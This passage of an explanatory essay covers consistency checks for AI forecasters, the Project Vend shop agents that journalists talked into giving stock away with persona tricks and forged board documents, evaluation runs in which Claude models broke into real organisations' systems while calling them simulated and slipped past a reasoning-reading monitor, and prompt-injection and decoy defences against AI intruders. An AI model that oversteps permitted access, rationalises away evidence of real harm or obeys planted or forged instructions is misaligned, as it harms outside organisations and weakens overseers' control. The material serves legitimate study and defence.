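A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities are coherent, so no trader can profit from them without knowing something about shares. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the checks for opposite questions and rewording.

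Agreement between models has the same weakness. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) describes how researchers trained two small models on medical calculations, then gave their written reasoning to five other models. With reasoning from either trained model, the five agreed with one another more often than before the training, but with reasoning from one of the two, they were no more accurate.

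A check that could detect an error may still miss it if nobody tests a situation where the error occurs. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often fell sharply just before it lost a loop of stones. Comparing its evaluations before and after each move would therefore have exposed a contradiction, but only in games where the opponent was already attacking a loop.

### Removing contradictions without adding accuracy

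The size of a contradiction can be calculated without knowing the right answer, which makes it a tempting training target. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising a model according to the best set of bets against it, and relates this to the standard used in logical induction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a similar training objective.

Early attempts to make models more consistent had narrow effects. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of consistency between opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions and adjusted its answers to remove any sure profit from betting against them. This made it more consistent on the checks used in the adjustment, but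 did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of consistent reasoning tended to do poorly on new scenarios.

A contradiction does not show which answer to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. But if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse.

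Yuan and colleagues compared several remedies on 1,587 questions, using forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to web search:

| Remedy | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Reduction in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | 100% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without further training | +4.0% | 100% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | 42–53% |
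| Training a model to reconcile them | −9.3% | 83–86% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did the least for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. The most accurate method trained a second model on the outcomes of earlier questions as well as on consistency, and gave it the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on combining the evidence behind the forecasts, rather than just making the numbers agree.

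Training a model for accuracy can also reduce its contradictions, but the effect may be modest. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast cut the sure profit a bettor could make from its answers by 15% on Paleka and colleagues' checks, though it became less consistent on opposite questions.

Once developers train a model on a particular check, passing that check is weaker evidence that its answers are right. Paleka and colleagues suggest using another AI system to keep inventing checks that the model is likely to fail.

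## Language-model agents at work: errors that cost the agent and errors that cost others

A contradiction between two forecasts does no harm until somebody acts on one of them, as language-model agents do. These agents use software tools, such as email or a web browser, to work on a task for hours or weeks. In 2025, Anthropic let one run a small shop, and customers soon learned how to get goods from it below cost. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests, in most cases while describing those computers as part of the exercise. The customers profited from the shop agent's errors, but the organisations had no way to exploit the errors that harmed them.

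### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

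The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing discounts. Some employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then got it to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

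The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius had quoted prices without checking its costs.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. If a shop buys something for $8 and normally sells it for $10, a 25% discount cuts the price to $7.50, and the shop loses 50 cents on every sale. An employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

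Claudius accepted that its discounts made no sense but still went back to them, whereas Yudkowsky expected an agent to stop repeating a bad trade once it noticed the loss. Poor memory partly explains Claudius's behaviour, since the business's full history was too long for the model to process at once and it had to rely on notes. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to do what customers asked. If so, the error came from training that optimised for something other than profit.

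Some of Claudius's other mistakes benefited no one. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink, which cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and one morning it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its generosity, by contrast, was exploitable because it was a bias in customers' favor. They lost nothing by asking for a lower price, and they often got one.

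### The second phase

Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, better web search and a way to collect payment before ordering. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

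The shop also gained a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Seymour Cash rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

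Anthropic had more success with a simple procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic.

Employees also tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. One proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. In a vote on what to call the chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company supported one name. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to run the business.

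### Seventy journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to break both versions. The newspaper's Joanna Stern described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima also published.

The first version, which used Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After more than 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. A colleague then accused it of breaking a company rule, which he had made up, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

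The second version had Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Long then produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

A human manager would probably have checked with the owner before giving away the stock. Forged documents can fool people too, but Stern thought these were obviously AI-generated. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as the conversation grew longer. Anthropic also noted that the model had fewer safeguards than the publicly released versions.

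### Agents in business in 2026

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, no longer thinks humans could do much better than AI at running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. Petersson has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells the idea of AI-run businesses.

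About 25 journalists at Fortune tested a newer agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and a forged letter on hotel notepaper describing a request as officially approved did not fool it. But it could not keep up with dozens of orders at once. It recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

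The shop in San Francisco has done worse. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people first had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

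The most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used some of the strongest models available. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent very little. A business run by one of the other models printed funeral programmes at short notice, made two sales and lost $503.

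Unlike Claudius, these agents lost money without anyone tricking them, and few new companies make a profit in just over three days. Still, the losses suggest that the agents were no better at finding customers than an ordinary beginner.

An agent can also try to make money at other people's expense. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, by the small company Bottleneck Labs, describes giving an agent a phone app to promote for 24 hours. The agent lied and sent spam, gained five users and earned nothing, and its balance fell from $350 to $250.50. In one of Anthropic's own business tests, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. An agent that fixes prices may be more profitable than Claudius, but its customers pay higher prices.

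### Better models or better procedures

Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions in overlapping steps, so we cannot tell from its results how much each contributed. Its employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of asking for discounts by the time the discounts fell. Separating the effects of the model and the procedures would require testing the old model with the new procedures and the new model with the old ones, both with the same customers.

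The trial at The Wall Street Journal is the closest thing to a comparison of the two versions, because the same determined person, Long, beat both. She spent hours on the first and had to forge documents for the second, so the second was probably harder to fool. But its newer model and supervisor were not enough to protect the shop.

Vendo's rejection of a forged letter looks like progress, but the two forgeries had different purposes. The letter was meant to get Vendo to buy things it had refused to buy, and even the first Claudius was good at refusing forbidden goods. Long used forged documents to ask the agents for generosity, which they were bad at refusing.

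For ordinary trade, the evidence for procedures is stronger. A shopkeeper that can always see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss by accident, whatever model it uses. Procedures help less against people who invent new tricks, because each one covers a mistake somebody has already foreseen. The overnight repairs to the poker program Libratus had the same limitation.

### Security tests that reached real systems

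AI companies test how well their models can attack computers to learn what safeguards the models need. In one common exercise, the model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

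In September, Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case, from January. A search of about 481 million further records found no other case as serious. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal in such tests.

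| Model | Harm outside the test | How it described its target | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took data about a real company's users and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
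| Internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system | Simulated, until near the end | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing budget |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up. The command for giving up didn't work, and the model tried to stop seven more times during the run.

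Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Such incidents can happen without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

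### How Mythos 5 discounted the evidence

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most serious. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet it could see was probably simulated, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. It never seriously tested this conclusion. When outside companies' security scanners installed the software, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

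Researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly said so about only 1%. This test resembled the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues. Here the copies were mostly right, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so while pursuing its task.

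The bias grew during the run. The researchers stopped at many points in the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence for real effects had only become stronger.

At one point, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Suppose continuing helps with the exercise, which is worth 1 unit to an agent, but does 100 units of harm if the target is real. The expected utility of continuing is then 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4, so the agent should stop even though it is 95% sure that the target is not real. When a researcher asked Mythos 5 why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and called the earlier figure a lazy hedge. The model often adjusted its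 beliefs to fit what it was doing, when it should have acted on those beliefs. When it admitted some risk and the researchers challenged it to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the agent cares about harm to strangers. An agent that did not care could continue without making any error of reasoning. Anthropic found signs of both problems, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In one experiment, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The model then said it was real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but was about as likely as before to go on acting outside the test. This suggests that the belief had little effect on its decision. But complete indifference would not explain why the model never went on to upload the software by its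 original route when a line in the output stated outright that a host was on the public internet.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, and it questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of the researchers' reruns. Further evidence that the company was real had no effect. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

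Nobody has found a single cause for the bias in Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Similarly, KataGo may have misjudged loops of stones because dangerous ones were rare in its training.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had received false information about where they were. It withdrew that view in September, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic, which has brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

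### Who paid, and who could have used the error

Claudius's mistakes cost its shop money, which went to customers. These customers knew about the bias, could message the agent, and got something they wanted.

The organisations that the security tests harmed had none of these advantages. They did not know that the agents existed, and the two that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions. Knowing that Mythos 5 was inclined to think it was in a simulation would not have kept it out of their systems. Defenders may be able to exploit other weaknesses in an AI intruder, such as by planting text for it to read, but the mistaken belief in a simulation only made these intruders more willing to attack.

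The researchers running the tests had some power over the models. When they reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once 90% of the time. If it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. But the researchers had this power because they could write the agent's instructions, and they would have had more if the agent had reasoned better. Someone who wanted to attack a real company might also benefit from an agent that was too ready to believe its targets were imaginary. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

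Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through an automatic monitor meant to catch such errors, which normally reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

A departure from ideal rationality can make an agent more dangerous without making it easier to defeat. Such a departure may also last longer than an error that costs the agent money. Claudius's losses appeared in its accounts within weeks, but the intrusion in January went unnoticed until August. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had reported a case of its own.

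### Whether newer models make the error less often

Anthropic built simulated versions of the tests and ran eight models on them. In one scenario, which copied the original exercise, researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Another scenario gave the models ordinary software work that they could not finish without testing or breaking the boundary of a closed environment.

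| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The more capable models were not reliably more careful. Mythos 5.1, the most capable, never tried to leave the closed environment, but it took a severely harmful action more often than Opus 4.6 did. The percentages probably overstate how often the models would misbehave in normal use, because another AI system was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that concluded they were in a simulation were also right this time, so their actions are less worrying than the same actions would be on the real internet.

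Training seems to help. Anthropic has exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises like these and another without them. Anthropic released the version without them because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made a model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

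This fits Bales's point that removing a flaw can have drawbacks as well as benefits. A company may leave a flaw in place because it overestimates the drawbacks of fixing it, even when a fix already exists.

### Agents that are efficient in every domain

Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument can correctly reply that these agents' failures do not logically refute it. The argument applies only to agents that are efficient relative to humans in every domain that matters, and an agent that believes it is a Soviet vending machine is obviously not one of them.

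But the reply doesn't cover the period before agents reach that point, and people may first have to deal with dangerous agents during that period. By autumn 2026, AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Weeks later, three of the leading models lost money in all 15 of their businesses. Mythos 5 was skilled enough to enter a security company's database, but it missed evidence that its own copies could recognise. The best models are still unreliable on some easy questions.

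One possible reason for this unevenness is that developers can check a proof or a computer program automatically, so training can correct errors in them millions of times. Checking whether a customer is lying or whether a strange network is real is much harder to automate. If that is the explanation, models could stay far ahead of people in mathematics for some time while still making mistakes about their surroundings that a careful person would avoid.

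Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky's side. The newest Claude models showed less biased reasoning than most earlier ones, and Anthropic says this happened before it was tracking the problem closely. General improvements in training had apparently reduced an error that nobody was specifically trying to fix. If this continues, people will probably find fewer mistakes of the kind Long exploited.

More efficient agents would not necessarily be safer. Efficiency measures how well an agent serves its own preferences. A fully efficient agent in Mythos 5's position would have recognised that it was on the real internet, because people could tell from the same evidence. Whether it then stopped would depend on how much it cared about the companies affected.

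## Decoys and planted text: using an AI intruder's weaknesses for defence

An AI intruder decides what to do next by reading file names, web pages and login messages on the systems it attacks, and the defender controls all of these. Since 2024, security researchers have planted text and fake targets on test machines to mislead such agents. The early results were very good, but some depended on a flaw that AI developers are trying to remove.

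### Text that acts as an instruction

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text. It has no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so it may treat a sentence in a document as if its user had written it. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward private files to a stranger. An intruder that runs on a language model can have the same flaw, and it has to read text that its target wrote.

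### Mantis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe a defence called Mantis, which works in four steps:

1. Mantis sets up a decoy beside the machine's real services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in.
2. It waits until an agent breaks into the decoy. Ordinary users have little reason to do this, so it is good evidence of an attack. The researchers also found agents easier to steer once their attack seemed to be working.
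3. It adds an instruction to the decoy's reply. The instruction is invisible on a normal screen, but the agent reads the raw text.
4. The instruction either sends the agent into an endless maze of fake folders or gets it to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's own computer. Breaking into the attacker's computer raises legal and ethical problems.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attack agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three practice machines with flaws that were very easy to exploit, with ten runs for each combination. Without Mantis, they usually succeeded in at least nine of the ten runs. With it, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis trapped the agent or got into its computer in about 95%. The easy targets made the test demanding, because an agent that can quickly exploit a real flaw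 has less need to attack a decoy. When Mantis failed, the agent had often failed in its attack on the decoy and moved on before reaching the planted instruction.

No agent in the maze tried to turn back, even though a single folder could contain thousands of others. A person would soon have become suspicious. The long lists of folders also made the attack more expensive, because the attacker paid for all the text the model read.

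### False leads

Most of the 15 techniques that Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tested in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* give the intruder false information, such as fake passwords, false version numbers and notes claiming that a machine has no flaws. Only one technique requires prompt injection. The researchers tried the techniques on agents running four models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, a planted item had its intended effect 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. Adding an injected instruction helped a few techniques but made most less effective, often because the model or the service running it detected the manipulation.

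In a fuller test, an agent running GPT-4o attacked each of 11 practice machines three times with ten planted items on it and three times without. It never broke in when the items were present. The reported 100% success rate for the defence includes four machines that the agent also failed to break into without the items.

### Tests on newer models

All those models are now several generations old. Roh, Ryu and colleagues tested a different defence on more recent attackers in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). Before any attack, a language model reads a web application's code and plans decoy pages and fake credentials for it. Once a visitor interacts with a decoy or otherwise reveals itself to be an attacker, a fixed program sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

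One attacker was Claude Opus 4.8. The other was ARTEX, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is a free attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Both attackers were instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real break-ins without decoys | Real break-ins with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
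| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

The new tasks are the fairest test, because the researchers had not used them to design the defence. Only 31 of the 40 runs behind the first zero were valid. In about half of all its runs against decoys, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy instead of the real target. By contrast, Roh and colleagues cite another 2026 system that places decoys beside the real weak point but leaves that point open. It cut attackers' success only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

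The arrangement can still fail if an attack succeeds before the intruder reveals itself. An intruder that changes its identity would also start again as a new visitor.

The security company Horizon3.ai found a similar limit to decoys that leave the real target open. Its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton in which 21 models read descriptions of computer systems and marked what they would attack. The models marked the decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers who had answered the same kind of questions. Decoys had drawn the humans away from real flaws but did not do so with the models, which tended to mark both. Horizon3.ai therefore recommends using decoys to detect AI intruders but advises against relying on them to protect real targets.

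When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time. This may not be irrational, because the model was only marking the trap on a questionnaire and faced no penalty for doing so. An agent that expected to lose access to its target for attacking a trap might be more careful.

### Whether the weakness survives retraining

A defender who relies on a weakness needs it to persist in the next generation of models. Vulnerability to prompt injection is a poor candidate because developers have strong reasons to remove it. Criminals can use it to hijack helpful agents, much as customers talked Anthropic's shop agent into giving away its stock. If developers succeed, intruders that run on the same models will also ignore a defender's planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues accept that Mantis will work only as long as the flaw persists.

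Prompt injection is becoming harder to exploit. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong injection succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The 2026 figures come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. When Opus 5 controlled a web browser in Anthropic's own software, no attack worked in any of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside test of injections planted in material the model reads.

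Progress against prompt injection is uneven across developers and kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when the injection came through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how an intruder would encounter a defender's text. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Attackers can also choose an older or less robust model, so planted text may lose its effect on them more slowly than the best figures suggest.

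False leads should keep working for longer than injected instructions, because developers can train a model not to obey instructions it finds in a file, but they cannot train it to recognise which of two ordinary-looking passwords is fake. The defender knows which is fake and the agent cannot deduce it, as with the person hiding a coin in the earlier example. The agent could still learn to be more suspicious of every password, though that would have its own disadvantages.

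### Intruders that look for traps

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured that cost by preparing a GPT-4o agent for their traps in several ways:

| Preparation | Traps that still worked | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | Not measured |
| Extracts from the researchers' paper | 78% | 9% |
| A warning in its standing instructions | 1% | 94% |
| Training on examples | 11% | 49% |
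| A majority vote of several methods | 14% | 25% |

The warned agent avoided nearly every trap, but it also rejected nearly everything else, so it could hardly attack anything. The researchers write that "total skepticism leads to paralysis". The majority vote was the best compromise. Even so, if each trap has a 14.19% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1419)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

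This calculation assumes that the traps work independently. That probably overstates the defender's chances, because an agent that recognises one trap will often recognise similar ones. If Gray Swan's attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent, a success rate of 4.7% on one attempt would have risen to 99% after a hundred, but it rose only to 63%.

A more recent result is worse for defenders. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave AI attackers an explanation of the known signs of common decoy systems. The attackers then correctly identified 97% of decoys, up from 19%, and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Without the explanation, they had seen much the same evidence but had not understood what it meant.

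The two studies' results probably differ because they used different bait. Cordeiro and colleagues used widely available decoy programs, whose quirks anyone can look up. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used many short pieces of text that resembled things found on real machines. A defender should therefore avoid standard decoys, or at least remove their known quirks. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) criticises earlier research for often treating an attacker's ability to recognise decoys as fixed. In Cordeiro's experiment, a change of instructions alone greatly altered that ability.

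Newer models may also become suspicious without a warning. In Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested influenced a choice in 43% of cases, up from 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But suspicion does not always make an agent stop. Mythos 5 kept attacking real companies partly because it thought they were simulated, and an intruder that reasons the same way might keep attacking a decoy.

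### Using a trap without revealing it

People who run an AI intruder could study its failed attacks and repair it, much as the makers of Libratus did overnight, so a weakness may last longer if the defender exploits it discreetly. An agent stuck in a maze of folders produces a strange record and a large bill, and taking over the attacker's computer is even harder to hide. A fake password that silently alerts the defender reveals much less, as long as the defender doesn't react obviously.

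Sending the intruder to a copy can also mislead its operators. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks with decoys, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working attack. In five of the 30, it correctly identified one item as a decoy but reported another planted secret as real. The operators would presumably find out that the secret was fake when they tried to use it, and might then look for the trap.

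The evidence is weakest on whether these defences need to stay secret. Roh and colleagues ran each task once in each set-up, so ARTEX's operators had no chance to learn from a failure and try again. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the traps, but tested it on reworded versions of known examples rather than in a series of real attacks. Mantis and the tool from *Cloak, Honey, Trap* are public, so attackers can study them in advance.

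### Whether people benefit from vulnerable AI

Pasquini and colleagues call prompt injection a potential "strategic asset" for defenders. By extension, one could argue that people are safer if much more powerful systems keep some weakness, because it might let people stop a system that turned against them.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers took part in the attack on KataGo, gave reasons to doubt this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay is mainly about helpers, the AI systems that people use to train or check a more powerful one. Suppose a helper scores the main system's answers and wrongly gives full marks to a certain kind of nonsense. Training will then push the main system towards that nonsense, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. If all AI systems stay vulnerable, people may be able to trick a dangerous one, but their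 tools for making it safe will also be less reliable.

An AI with good intentions would be at risk too, because a hostile government or another AI could trick it into acting against the people it serves. The essay compares the possible result to nuclear deterrence, but predicts it would be less stable because more parties could attack and attackers would be harder to identify. FAR.AI was less worried about a well-intentioned system that could fix its own weaknesses.

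In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that a solution would come later, and a 35% chance that it would never come. A solution only had to ensure that nobody could exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. Small exploitable errors might therefore remain, since an AI that others could always cheat out of an extra 10% in a trade would still meet that standard.

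Defenders who use AI face a version of the helper problem. Roh and colleagues also tested their defence with a language model that read the intruder's recent traffic and created new decoys during the attack. An intruder that guessed this could plant instructions for the defender's model in its own requests. The simpler version runs no language model during an attack, so it doesn't have this weakness. Against ARTEX, both versions protected every real target, and the researchers found no significant difference between them on the other measures.
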